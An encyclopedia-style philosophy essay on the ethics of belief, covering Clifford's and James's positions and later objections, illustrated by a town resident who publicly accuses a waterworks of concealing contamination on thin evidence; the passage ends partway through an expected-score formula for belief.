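# The ethics of belief and public debate

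## What the ethics of belief asks, and why public debate raises it

The ethics of belief is the philosophical study of whether believing, like acting, has standards that a person can meet or fail. Its questions involve epistemology (the theory of knowledge), ethics and the philosophy of mind. Is it ever wrong to believe something on thin evidence, and if so, is the wrong a moral one or only a lapse in thinking? Must people look for evidence, or is it enough to respond well to the evidence they have? The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the subject its name in an 1877 essay, and the American philosopher William James answered him in 1896. The questions are older, and *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces them back through Kant and Pascal to Locke and Descartes.

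Many beliefs concern hardly anyone except the believer. If a man wrongly thinks there is milk in the fridge, he has to drink his coffee without it. But when someone makes a claim in public, other people have to decide whether to repeat it or act on it, and it may be an accusation against someone.

Suppose a resident at a town's public meeting is about to say that the waterworks is hiding contamination. She sincerely believes it, because her neighbour has had stomach cramps for a week and a stranger has written online that the waterworks is withholding bad test results. She has not asked to see any results or asked the stranger how he knows.

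She may have been wrong to believe the accusation on those two grounds. She may also have been wrong not to check it, when a phone call might have settled a good deal. If she speaks, she may wrong the people who run the waterworks, or the neighbours she frightens. Any of these charges can be true without the others. If she keeps the belief to herself, nobody can complain of her speech, and an enemy of the waterworks manager could make the same accusation without believing it.

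The case raises two separate questions. The first is whether moral standards apply to belief at all, so that the resident could deserve blame for what she believes before she says anything. The second is which epistemic norms people could share when they disagree about the issue under debate. An epistemic norm is a standard for believing or inquiring well, judged by truth, evidence or knowledge. Answering one question does not settle the other. The whole town might agree to distrust any report that nobody can trace to a source, yet disagree about whether ignoring that rule is immoral or merely foolish. Or everyone might agree that careless belief is a moral failing, while the resident and the engineer who runs the plant each think the other is careless. A public meeting raises both questions together because the resident wants to persuade people who do not already agree with her, so she needs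 reasons that they too will count as reasons.

### Believing, withholding, accepting, asserting

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, whether or not one ever says so. Most beliefs are ordinary, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, which are both examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Belief also comes in degrees. A common scale runs from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true) and ties each number to a bet. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than shut has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is shut.

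A person who has considered a claim can believe it, disbelieve it (take it to be false), or withhold judgment (neither believe nor disbelieve it). Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, match each attitude to a state of the evidence. Someone looking at a lawn in daylight should believe that there is something green in front of her. Anyone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour. Everyone should withhold judgment on whether the number of ducks in existence is even, since the evidence makes an odd number just as likely.

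Withholding, also called suspending judgment, is more than lacking an opinion. A townsman who has never heard the rumour about the water has no belief about it, but he is not withholding either. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, Friedman (2024) argues that suspending judgment is an attitude towards a question, and that it resembles curiosity because it includes some interest in the answer, even if the person is doing nothing to find it. Her opponent in that exchange, Matt McGrath, thinks a person can suspend judgment and also drop the inquiry, for instance because the evidence is too messy to allow further progress. If Friedman is right, the resident who moves from belief to withholding still has some interest in the answer.

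Acceptance, unlike belief on most accounts, is a matter of choice. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for action or argument, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build her research on a theory she does not think literally true. Conversely, in an example of Michael Bratman's, someone believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until he has checked, because so much depends on it. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" in several technical senses, but the basic contrast is useful to the resident. She can boil her water tonight, accepting for that purpose that it is unsafe, while withholding judgment on whether it is. Even Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get the evidence they lack.

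To assert something is to claim that it is true, and assertion has norms. When someone makes a flat statement, a hearer can ask "How do you know?", and the speaker cannot dismiss the question by saying she never claimed to know. If she replies "Well, I think so", people take her to have weakened her claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes these patterns in detail. They are part of the case for Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Many philosophers find that rule too strict. Some require only that the assertion be true, others that it be reasonable to believe, and Paul Grice's older maxim forbids saying things for which one lacks adequate evidence.

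The resident does not know that the waterworks is hiding anything, so Williamson's rule forbids her speech. A rule that required only truth would permit the speech if she happened to be right, though she cannot yet tell whether she is. Kvanvig says in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the dispute accept that breaking such a norm is worth it when someone's life is at stake, and a poisoned water supply might be that sort of emergency. But she could warn people without accusing anyone by reporting that her neighbour is ill and asking when the waterworks last tested the water.

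### Evidence, and how much is enough

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* defines evidence for or against a claim as, roughly, any information relevant to whether the claim is true. It adds that only the evidence a person has can justify her in believing something. Test results locked in a cabinet at the waterworks therefore neither justify the resident's belief nor count against it.

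Even within her own mind, it is unclear what counts as evidence. Suppose she heard last month that a stomach bug was going round her neighbour's office, but has forgotten it. If her evidence includes everything in her memory, the forgotten fact weakens her case even though she cannot recall it. If it includes only what she is thinking of now, the fact does not count. An intermediate view counts whatever she could easily recall on reflection.

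Her evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the accusation makes two claims, that the water is contaminated and that the waterworks knows this and is concealing it. The neighbour's illness is weak evidence for the first, since stomach cramps have many causes, and almost no evidence for the second, for which she has only the stranger's word. Suppose, generously, that she is 60 per cent confident that the water is contaminated, and 60 per cent confident that the waterworks is hiding the contamination if there is any. Her confidence in the whole accusation should then be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, so she should think it more likely false than true.

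Evidentialism is the view that one should believe only what one's evidence sufficiently supports, but there are different standards for what counts as sufficient. An undemanding standard requires only that the evidence make the claim more likely true than not, which means a probability above 0.5. Many evidentialists ask for evidence strong enough that the belief, if true, would count as knowledge, which may require a much higher probability. In Stewart Cohen's version, the standard varies with the conversation, so the same evidence might be enough in a chat between neighbours but too little at a public meeting. There is some reason to doubt that any fixed probability can serve as the threshold. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can be 99.99 per cent confident that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, with less confidence, that her son is at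 school.

A person can also have good evidence for a claim but believe it for some other reason. If the resident had read a damning laboratory report but believed the accusation only because of a quarrel over her water bill, evidentialists would say that her evidence justified the claim but that her belief was unjustified.

John Locke made the basic demand nearly two centuries before Clifford. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he held that people should proportion their assent to the evidence, by degrees that run from belief through conjecture and doubt to disbelief. In a chapter on religious enthusiasm, which Boespflug and Pasnau date to the 1700 edition in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, he wrote that a lover of truth never holds a claim with "greater assurance than the proofs it is built upon will warrant". He considered this a duty owed to God, and thought that anyone who believes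 without reason and hits on the truth is "in the right but by chance". He also held that hearsay weakens with each remove from the original witness, however many people pass it on, a rule that fits online posts.

Opponents can share norms of belief and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, notes that differing background knowledge licenses different inferences from the same piece of evidence. A resident who remembers the town covering up a chemical spill will read the stranger's post differently from the plant engineer, who knows that an outside laboratory does the testing, and neither need be reasoning badly. Some disputes that seem to be about standards come from such differences in knowledge, and the parties can go a long way towards ending them by telling each other what they know. Disputes that continue after that are harder to resolve.

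### Moral, epistemic and prudential norms

Someone who tells the resident that she ought not to believe the accusation could be making an epistemic criticism, that her evidence is too weak. They could be making a moral criticism, that by believing it she wrongs the people who run the waterworks. Or they could be giving prudential advice, that the belief will keep her awake at night and embarrass her on Thursday. Prudential norms usually depend on what a person wants, but some philosophers think that moral and epistemic norms bind people whatever they want.

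Epistemic and prudential norms can conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and the teenage son explains that he has taken up transcendental meditation and has been burning incense. The evidence that he is smoking cannabis is moderate but not compelling, and the parent knows that coming to see him as a habitual drug user would badly damage their relationship. The epistemic norm is to follow the evidence, but the prudential norm is to withhold judgment, or even to believe the son's explanation if the parent can. For a parent who regards the occasional joint as a healthy sign of contempt for authority, the prudential norm may be the opposite, even though the evidence is the same.

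Philosophers disagree about whether the norms settle what the first parent should believe, all things considered. Some rank the norms to get an answer. Others think that at least some of the norms share no common scale, and that often there is no answer. Value monists hold that only one kind of value, usually an epistemic one, can generate norms for belief. On an epistemic version of that view, the parent's fears for the relationship may be a reason to talk to the son, but they are no reason to believe him.

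There is a similar gap between epistemic and moral fault. The weakness of the resident's evidence shows an epistemic fault. Calling it a moral fault as well requires the further premise that people have a moral duty to meet their epistemic obligations, and that premise needs its own argument. Much of the question about moral standards for belief depends on whether anyone can give a good one.

### Norms for a moment and norms over time

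Evidentialists usually hold that a person is justified in believing a claim at a given moment if and only if her evidence at that moment supports believing it. How she got the evidence doesn't matter. Suppose the resident had spent a month reading only the waterworks' opponents, and had collected forty detailed reports against it and nothing in its favour. Her evidence on the night of the meeting might well support her belief, even though she had made a mistake by reading only one side during the month before.

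So norms for a moment require that the evidence support the belief now, while norms over time require that the person has inquired and stayed open to correction. She can also fail the first while meeting the second, if she works honestly through the records and then believes more than they show. The norms over time still apply after she sits down. If the manager reads out a clean set of results, she has to consider them, though she need not take them at face value. Virtue epistemologists such as Linda Zagzebski regard the norms over time as more basic, because they think good belief comes from cultivating good intellectual character.

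No norm of inquiry can require people to check everything. A boss who investigates each candidate's entire past and calls every reference never hires anyone. The resident has a better excuse for haste than most, because if she is right, people are drinking the water while she checks. How much she should have checked before the meeting depends on how much time and effort it would have taken, and one call to the waterworks would have taken very little.

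### The positions

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what someone in the resident's place owes others. Clifford held that believing on too little evidence wrongs other people. James held that some beliefs are permissible without sufficient evidence, within limits he tried to state. On another view, the duties apply to inquiry and speech, not to belief itself, so the resident would be responsible for the phone call she did not make and the speech she is about to give. Defenders of moral encroachment hold that moral stakes affect how much evidence a justified belief needs, which matters when the belief is an accusation. Others hold that everyone must help maintain the epistemic commons, the shared store of information, reasons and perspectives that a community draws on. Under the ideal of public reason, those who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that reasonable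 citizens can accept. This ideal concerns what the resident may ask the town to do about the waterworks.

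## Clifford's view that believing on too little evidence wrongs others

Clifford held that anyone who believes something on too little evidence wrongs other people, even if the belief turns out to be true. He first defended this view on 11 April 1876 before the Metaphysical Society, a debating club whose members included the poet Tennyson, Archbishop Manning, the biologist T. H. Huxley and the politician William Gladstone. The founders had at first wanted to exclude opponents of Christianity, but soon decided that including them would make the debates livelier. Clifford was one of those opponents and the Society's youngest member. Many believers feared that attacking Christian doctrine would undermine morality, and Clifford argued in return that it was immoral to believe without evidence. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, the editor of the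 *Contemporary Review* seems to have lost his job for publishing the paper in 1877.

### The shipowner and the agitators

In Clifford's best-known case, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He knows that she was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have hinted that she may not be seaworthy. He considers paying for an overhaul but talks himself out of it. He tells himself that the ship has come through many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many unhappy families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

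Clifford, who had once survived a shipwreck himself according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he reached his conviction by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then changes the ending, so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. He considers the owner exactly as guilty as before, though nobody finds him out, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief and whether his evidence entitled him to it.

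The less famous case takes place on an island where some inhabitants follow a religion without original sin or eternal punishment. A rumour spreads that they use unfair means to teach it to children, and even that they steal children and hide them from their families. Some of the other islanders form a society to stir up the public. They publish grave accusations against individual citizens and try to damage them in their professions. The outcry leads to an official Commission, which finds the accused innocent. The agitators could easily have discovered this if they had inquired fairly. From then on the islanders distrust the agitators' judgment and no longer consider them honourable. Here too Clifford adds a variant, in which an even more careful investigation proves the accused guilty. The agitators' belief would then have been true, but they would have had no more right to it than before.

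This second case is already about public debate. The shipowner harms his passengers by sending them to sea, which requires no persuasion, whereas the agitators do harm by publicly accusing particular people in order to change what everyone else believes. Clifford mentions no money at stake for the agitators, and he grants that they believed their charges sincerely and conscientiously, so he is not accusing them of lying. The variant in which the accusations turn out to be true also matters more here, because it can win the agitators trust that their methods do not deserve. They would say that events had proved them right and that people should believe them next time, and Clifford concedes that people might.

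Clifford leaves out a point in the agitators' favor. Their public accusations led to the Commission, and might have exposed a real crime if the accused had been guilty. But the agitators could have called for an inquiry without first declaring anyone guilty.

### Why blame the belief as well as the act

One objection is that the wrong in both cases lies in what people did. The shipowner could have been certain that his ship was sound and still had her inspected, and the agitators could have been certain of their charges and still examined both sides before publishing. Clifford partly agrees. He grants that even a man who can't shake off a belief can choose how to act on it, and that people who can't yet control their thoughts need a plain rule about actions. But he thinks such a rule is not enough, and he argues that the belief must be judged too.

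1. Belief cannot be severed from action. A belief that had no influence on what a person does would hardly be a belief at all. If it does not lead to action now, it remains in store and guides action later.
2. A prior belief spoils later inquiry. Someone who is already convinced, or who even wants to be, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt.
3. Every belief feeds a common inheritance. People think with words and methods that earlier generations made and that later ones will receive from them, so no belief is purely private.
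4. Careless believing makes a person credulous. Each lapse weakens the power to doubt and to weigh evidence, even if the particular belief does no damage.
5. Credulity invites others to lie. If a man believes whatever comforts him, his friends learn to tell him comforting things and stop caring whether they are true.
6. No belief, then, is without effect on other people, and the judgment passed on the shipowner and the agitators applies to every belief that outruns its evidence.

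He concludes that believing anything "upon insufficient evidence" is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone".

Clifford explains the fourth step by comparing credulity with theft. A thief may do no harm by transferring money, since the victim may not miss it or might have spent it badly. But the thief has made himself dishonest, and a society of thieves is no longer a society. Clifford thinks that a society that loses the habit of testing what it hears is likewise in more danger than one that merely holds some false beliefs. In *Clifford, William Kingdon*, Oliveira lists a further harm, which is that whatever a person infers from an ungrounded belief is ungrounded too.

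The third step is an early version of the idea of an epistemic commons, and it explains why Clifford applies the duty to everyone, not only to statesmen and philosophers. A villager's few remarks in the alehouse may help a superstition survive or die out, and a working man's wife passes beliefs on to her children. Clifford is gentler with people who were brought up to dread doubt, and suggests that their teachers may be to blame. He is hardest on the man who suppresses his doubts and avoids the books and company that might revive them.

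When someone protests that he is too busy to study a question properly, Clifford answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." This is less harsh than it sounds, because the busy man can meet his obligation by withholding judgment instead of studying the question.

The steps are not equally strong. Clifford has already admitted that a convinced man can still choose to have his ship inspected, so a man can hold a belief without acting on it, at least for a while. The argument therefore depends largely on the second step. The shipowner might avoid the problem it describes by hiring a surveyor who has no opinion about the ship, although he would still choose the surveyor and decide what to make of a bad report. The agitators cannot avoid it this way, because they are collecting the evidence themselves while already sure what it will show. The second step is most convincing in public controversy,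 where the people who gather evidence have often taken a side.

The fourth and fifth steps are claims about psychology, and Clifford supports them more with metaphors than with observations. His own writing contains a small example of the third step. He uses a steamship worked by Spanish engineers as an image of incompetence but gives no evidence about Spanish engineers. Casual remarks like this, which could easily be made in the alehouse, help prejudices survive.

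### Whom to believe, and when to act without believing

If people could believe only what they had checked for themselves, they would believe very little. Nobody can personally test a hundredth part of what science has found. The second part of Clifford's essay answers this worry with rules for trusting other people. A hearer needs reasonable grounds for thinking that a witness has

- veracity, meaning that he is trying to tell the truth as far as he knows it;
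- knowledge, meaning that he has had the opportunity to find out;
- judgment, meaning that he has made proper use of that opportunity.

Clifford complains that most people satisfy themselves that a man is honest and forget to ask whether he could know what he is telling them. His main examples are religious. Clifford argues that Muhammad's good character is excellent evidence of his sincerity, but no evidence that the figure he saw in the desert was an angel and not a hallucination.

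Clifford's rules allow a good deal of trust. A person who knows no chemistry may believe a chemist who says that a certain process yields a certain substance. The chemist's training encourages honesty and caution, other chemists test his results, and the layman can understand enough of the method to see that someone could verify the claim. But if the same chemist says that an atom of oxygen has kept exactly the same weight through all time, the layman should not believe it on his word, since no experiment could establish it. An Arctic explorer deserves belief about the cold and the depth of the sea where he has been. An old whaler who says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole does not, because he has had no means of finding out, even if somebody might measure the ice one day.

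Clifford says that if everybody in a town repeats a claim, their testimony is worth nothing unless at least one of them had the means of knowing and told the truth. In his view, someone who passes on a statement without testing it adds no support to it. This is stricter than Locke's rule that hearsay gets weaker with each step away from the original witness.

These rules allow the busy man more beliefs than it first appeared. He may have no time to learn chemistry, but he can believe the chemist. He must not, however, hold opinions on questions that he has not studied and on which he has found no one worth trusting.

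A person who withholds belief can still act, because Clifford lets people act on probabilities that they do not yet believe. Zamulinski (2013), in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, gives the example of a doctor who knows that several conditions could explain a patient's symptoms. She tries a treatment that works for one of them, sees what happens, and only then forms a belief about the cause. Until then, she accepts the diagnosis without believing it.

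This concession is consistent with the claim that belief and action cannot be severed, because Clifford needs belief to lead to action but doesn't need every action to rest on a belief. The concession is less helpful to campaigners than to the doctor. The doctor will learn something about the patient from the treatment, whereas publishing an accusation is a poor way to find out whether it is true.

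### How poor evidence becomes a moral matter

Believing on weak evidence seems to make the shipowner morally at fault only if people have a moral duty to meet their epistemic obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clifford relies on that premise but supports it unevenly. Sometimes he seems to treat epistemic duty as one kind of moral duty, and sometimes he seems not to distinguish the two. Elsewhere he argues for the connection, on the grounds that people have to rely on each other's testimony and that low standards in small matters spread to large ones.

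Zamulinski replies that Clifford never uses this premise and doesn't need it. Clifford starts from the moral limits on action, and derives limits on belief from the way beliefs produce actions. Zamulinski rebuilds the argument in the same way. A man might cut another person with a knife because he thinks this will drive out a demon. His desires may be kind, and if his beliefs were true he would be doing good. With the right set of delusions, a well-meaning person could do almost anything. Zamulinski argues that if morality placed no limits on belief, it would in effect place none on action. He concludes that people should try to avoid the false beliefs that would lead them to do wrong.

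That conclusion covers only some beliefs, so Zamulinski needs a further step to cover the rest. To make a safe exception, a person would have to notice that a claim lacks sufficient evidence, establish that believing it would do no harm, and then deliberately believe it. Zamulinski thinks this is impossible. The only workable policy is to try to avoid all belief without sufficient evidence, by studying subjects such as logic and statistics, learning to recognise real experts, and staying out of questions one is not qualified to judge.

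The weak point in Zamulinski's argument is the claim that there is no other policy. People can be strict in some areas and relaxed in others without picking out particular claims to believe. A magistrate might weigh every accusation carefully and never examine her opinions about cricket. Zamulinski would have to show that being lax in one area makes people lax in the other, so his argument also depends on Clifford's psychology of habit.

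Act utilitarians judge each action by its consequences for everyone it affects, and on an act-utilitarian reading Clifford judges each belief in the same way. The reading fits much of the essay, since nearly every reason he gives against careless belief is a harm that it causes or risks. It seems not to fit his remarks that an action is right or wrong for ever once someone has done it, and that a bad action stays bad whatever happens afterwards. Defenders of the reading answer that he meant the consequences a person could reasonably expect at the time. A doctor who prescribes the treatment most likely to work has acted rightly even if the patient dies, and by the same standard the shipowner acted wrongly even if the ship arrived. Bivona, however, regards Clifford as a critic of utilitarianism, because Clifford denied that any virtues concern only oneself and judged conduct by its service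 to the community.

Other interpreters doubt that the famous sentence should be central to the discussion. Nottelmann and Fessenbecker (2020), in *Honesty and inquiry*, call it essentially a rhetorical flourish. They see Clifford as a virtue ethicist influenced by Darwin and think the scheming shipowner is in important ways untypical of the believers Clifford blamed. Christian (2012), in *‘The ethics of belief’ and belief about ethics*, also sets the theory of evidence aside and treats the essay as a powerful piece of moral persuasion. *Reorienting Clifford’s evidentialism* (2024) keeps the evidentialist reading but bases it on social trust, which the article identifies as the core of Clifford's earlier moral writing. Mark Satta, in Justice Everywhere's *A Social Ethics of Belief*, thinks readers who remember only the ship and the slogan overlook the duty to inquire and its basis in what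 people owe one another.

Clifford repeats in the essay's closing summary that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "in all cases", so he seems to have meant the claim to be universal, contrary to the "flourish" reading. The readings that stress character and trust do identify the better part of his argument, though, and a reader can accept that part without accepting that such belief is "always" wrong.

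### Beliefs that seem to harm nobody

Critics objected almost at once to Clifford's claim that it is always wrong to believe on too little evidence. In 1878 William George Ward, the Catholic editor of the *Dublin Review*, described a villager who is convinced, on no evidence, that his village has a better cricket eleven than the next one. It is hard to believe that he has wronged anyone. Bivona calls the example an amusing reductio ad absurdum, but notes that Ward went on to defend the Catholic Church's refusal to let the faithful read sceptics such as Clifford, which was the attitude Clifford was attacking. More recently, Susan Haack makes the same point with a shopper who uncritically believes that she has picked the best apples in the supermarket. Richard Feldman imagines a patient in critical care who is more likely to survive because she believes, against the evidence, that she will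 recover. It would be odd to accuse her of a moral wrong. Oliveira reports that Haack and Feldman both keep the demand for evidence but defend it as an epistemic norm, without Clifford's moral grounds.

Clifford would reply that the villager is training himself in a bad habit. One plausible mechanism is that people usually want their beliefs to look well supported, so someone who believes without good evidence may lower his standard for good evidence and then accept other beliefs by that lower standard. But this is a reason to worry about only some people and some beliefs. Plenty of cricket supporters are biased about their team and careful at work. Clifford offers no evidence that the bias spreads, so by his own rule he should have withheld judgment on whether it always does.

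Stephen Grimm replies differently, as Oliveira also reports. Others may rely on any of us for information on any subject, and some of them may care about it a great deal. A stranger might ask the shopper where to find good apples, or bet on the villager's word. This is a good reason not to be cavalier, and it does not depend on a theory about habits. But it does not show that the unspoken belief already wrongs anyone, because the shopper could admit, if asked, that she never compared the apples.

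In the case of the hopeful patient, Zamulinski objects that no study has shown that a positive attitude improves cancer outcomes, and that this idea can make patients feel guilty for not getting well. These objections matter to anyone deciding what to tell a patient, but they are not enough to defend the universal principle, because a single possible case would refute it.

Even a defender of the act-utilitarian reading has to admit that some beliefs held on too little evidence may harm nobody. A student might learn by drilling alone that a certain form of argument is a fallacy, without grasping why. Her belief lacks sufficient evidence, but it protects her from bad arguments and may do no harm. The defender's natural response is to argue that people do best to follow a general rule against unsupported beliefs, because nobody can foresee which beliefs will matter and the harm from such beliefs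 as a whole outweighs the benefits. Such a rule can condemn the cricket supporter's carelessness as a policy even if his belief about his team has hurt nobody.

### Brogaard's objection

In *Wide-Scope Requirements and the Ethics of Belief*, Berit Brogaard (2014) denies that there is any general moral duty to withhold belief when evidence is lacking. On her reconstruction, Clifford reasons that beliefs held on thin evidence are likely to be false, that false beliefs may have harmful consequences, and that people should try not to cause such consequences. She then shows that a parallel argument leads to an absurd conclusion. False beliefs may also have good consequences. In her example, an evil doctor has invented a cure for cancer, but brain damage makes him think it is a poison, so he puts it in New York's water supply and saves thousands of lives. If people should try to bring about such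 good consequences, it would follow that they ought to believe only on insufficient evidence.

The parody works against her reconstruction, but it is much less effective against Clifford's own argument. Clifford judges people by what they were entitled to believe when they acted, and the doctor was trying to commit mass murder. He also argues that careless believing regularly damages judgment and trust, not just that a false belief might do harm. Accidental cures don't result from any comparable tendency.

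Brogaard's second case is harder to dismiss. Mary, a journalist, has strong evidence that a political movement would harm the country. A former friend who has invented a machine that detects beliefs threatens to kill her daughter unless Mary suppresses all her beliefs about the movement. Brogaard says Mary morally ought to suppress them, even if she has an epistemic obligation to hold them. So people do not always have a moral duty to meet their epistemic obligations. Suppressing the beliefs would not break Clifford's principle, which forbids believing without sufficient evidence but does not require believing everything the evidence supports. But if the inventor instead demanded that Mary believe the movement harmless, she ought to do that too, if she could, and the principle as Clifford stated it would be false.

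A Cliffordian could answer that the duty is real but that other duties can outweigh it, as the duty to save a life outweighs the duty not to lie. Brogaard objects, correctly, that this is not what Clifford said. She also objects that such a duty would be uninformative, since an act that is wrong unless something overrides the duty can equally be described as permissible unless something forbids it. But this second objection would make the ordinary duty to keep promises uninformative too. That duty is informative, because people who break promises owe an explanation and people who keep them normally do not. A duty of belief could work in the same way.

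Brogaard proposes a conditional requirement on belief and desire together. She argues that a belief alone does not make anyone act, so it is not a moral wrong by itself. In her example, a dean who envies a younger colleague comes to believe, mistakenly, that flaws in the colleague's record are a reason to deny her tenure. The dean acts on the belief and wrecks the colleague's career. On Brogaard's view, the dean was morally required to give up either the belief or the overriding desire to act on it. She compares this to a rule that burglars should leave sentimental items behind. A person can follow that rule by stealing only other things or by not stealing at all, so it doesn't imply that anyone ought to steal.

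The proposal explains why a belief about apples is innocent and the dean's belief is not. Brogaard also considers the reply that beliefs eventually corrupt action, as racist beliefs do when someone takes the stairs to avoid a black man waiting for the lift. She answers that this too involves an overriding desire, which people can give up. But a person who knows that such desires arise unexpectedly has good reason to work on the belief as well. Her proposal also fails to address Clifford's second step, because a conviction can distort how someone reads new evidence before she wants to act on that conviction. If the dean had decided to be scrupulously fair and reread the colleague's file, the belief that it was flawed could still have biased the whole rereading.

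### The resident and the waterworks

Clifford would say that the resident at the town meeting had no right to believe her accusation. The stranger who wrote about hidden test results fails all of Clifford's three tests, because she has no grounds for thinking him honest, well placed to know, or careful. Her evidence would be no better if forty neighbours had shared his post. The neighbour with stomach cramps can reliably report the cramps but not their cause. Clifford's rule for going beyond experience, set out in the last part of his essay, is to assume that what we do not know is like what we do know. By that rule, the cramps would be evidence of a problem with the water only if cramps in the town usually came from the water.

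She resembles the agitators more than the shipowner. She is sincere and has nothing to gain, she is about to accuse particular people in public, and she may be able to get the evidence that could clear them by making a phone call. If the waterworks turned out to be guilty, she would have been right by luck, and the town would probably trust her next accusation more than it should. She can still boil her water, warn her neighbours that someone is ill, or demand the test results. In each case she would be acting on a probability, and demanding the results would also bring in evidence.

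It is harder to say whether she has wronged anyone if she believes the accusation and says nothing. Brogaard would say that she has not, so long as she has no overriding desire to act on it, and Clifford's general claims about habit and the fate of mankind are too speculative to show otherwise. But if she is already certain of a cover-up when the manager reads out clean results at the meeting, she is likely to take them as part of it. Her belief therefore makes it harder for her to give the people she suspects the fair hearing she owes them.

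## James's view that some beliefs may run ahead of the evidence

William James accepted most of what Clifford asked of believers, but he denied that it is "always" wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. In his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), he defended a right to hold religious beliefs that the evidence cannot establish, though his argument applies well beyond religion. Magnus (2020) points out in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism* that a single permissible belief on insufficient evidence would refute Clifford's universal claim. James went further and tried to describe in general when such beliefs are permissible.

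### Genuine options

James uses "hypothesis" for anything that someone might propose for belief. A hypothesis is live for a person if it strikes her as a real possibility, and dead otherwise. His audience could not take seriously the claims of the Mahdi, a redeemer whom some Muslims expect, but an Arab listener might, even one who did not follow the Mahdi. Liveness therefore depends on the person rather than the claim, and James measures it by her willingness to act.

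An option is a choice between two hypotheses. James calls it genuine if it is all of the following:

- Living: both hypotheses are live. For his audience, "be a theosophist or be a Mohammedan" was a dead option, while "be an agnostic or be a Christian" was a living one.
- Forced: there is no way to avoid choosing. Going out with an umbrella or without one is not a forced option, because a person can stay at home. Nor is "call my theory true or call it false", because a listener can decline to judge. "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced.
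- Momentous: the opportunity is unique, the stake is significant and the decision is irreversible. If any one of these is missing, James calls the option trivial. An invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole would qualify. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis faces only a trivial option, because if the experiments are inconclusive he has lost nothing but time.

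James's discussion of religion suggests that an option is forced when withholding belief loses the same good as disbelieving. He calls the religious option forced because someone who waits for more evidence loses the good that belief would bring, just as surely as someone who disbelieves. He compares the waiting agnostic to a man who puts off proposing marriage until he is sure that the woman will prove an angel. This test is better than asking whether we must "accept it or go without it", because anyone can put any claim in that form. Every option would then be forced, including the scientific ones that James says are not.

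### The thesis, and how much of Clifford survives it

James argues that our "passional nature" may and must decide a genuine option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". He uses the term for hopes and fears, but also for prejudice, imitation, partisanship and the pressure of one's social set.

James uses "must" to mean that nobody can avoid a decision of this kind, although the word sounds like a duty to believe. Leaving the question open is also a choice based on feeling, and it also risks missing the truth. Jackman argues in *Was William James an Evidentialist?* that James consistently defended a right to believe. James had written of a duty in an unsigned 1875 book review, but he gave up the word with little resistance when the philosopher Chauncey Wright objected, and he later thought "The Right to Believe" would have been a better title for the lecture.

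James limits the right to believe ahead of the evidence. He says that nobody can decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars. He also holds that the intellect should settle any question it can. Nietzsche, by contrast, proposed choosing all beliefs by how well they serve life, as Ziska (2015) explains in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*.

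James accepts most of everyday evidentialism. He thinks scientific questions almost never present genuine options, because the facts of nature do not depend on us and there is seldom any hurry. It made no difference to most of his listeners whether they had a theory of X-rays, so it was better for them to have none and keep weighing the reasons. He wants scientists to care about their pet hypotheses, since a man with no interest in the result makes a poor investigator, but he thinks the best investigator is equally nervous about being deceived. James extends the same caution to "human affairs in general", where he thinks a false belief to act on is seldom better than no belief. Law courts are an exception, because judges have to decide cases on the best evidence they can get at the time.

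In the preface to *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), James agrees with his critics that people in general most lack "criticism and caution, not faith". He says it would be a misuse of the opportunity to preach the liberty of believing to "a miscellaneous popular crowd". A public meeting is such a crowd, so a speaker who quotes James there to excuse a weakly supported claim is going against his advice.

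### Believing truth and avoiding error

James's thesis rests on his argument that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are separate laws of belief, though they sound like one command. Someone who avoids a false belief does not necessarily gain a true one, since she may believe a different falsehood or nothing at all. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton University course notes, illustrates the conflict by taking each law to its extreme. A person who cared only about believing truths could believe everything, contradictions included, and would miss no truth, while a person who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing.

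Everyone has to balance the risk of error against the risk of ignorance, and James thinks people do this by temperament. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound, and he attributes Clifford's caution to a private horror of being duped. That is unfair to Clifford, who gave reasons for his caution, chiefly that careless belief harms other people. But those reasons support a view about how bad error is compared with ignorance, and James is right that such a view is not part of the evidence about, say, a ship.

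James wrote no formula for the balance. Later philosophers have reconstructed one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces it from Carl Hempel in 1962 to recent work by Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Suppose that withholding scores 0, that a true belief gains T, and that a false belief loses F, where T and F are both positive. If the claim has probability p, then:

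1. The expected score for believing is p × T − (1 − p) × F.
2. Believing does better than withholding when this is above 0, which means that p × T is greater than (1 − p) × F.
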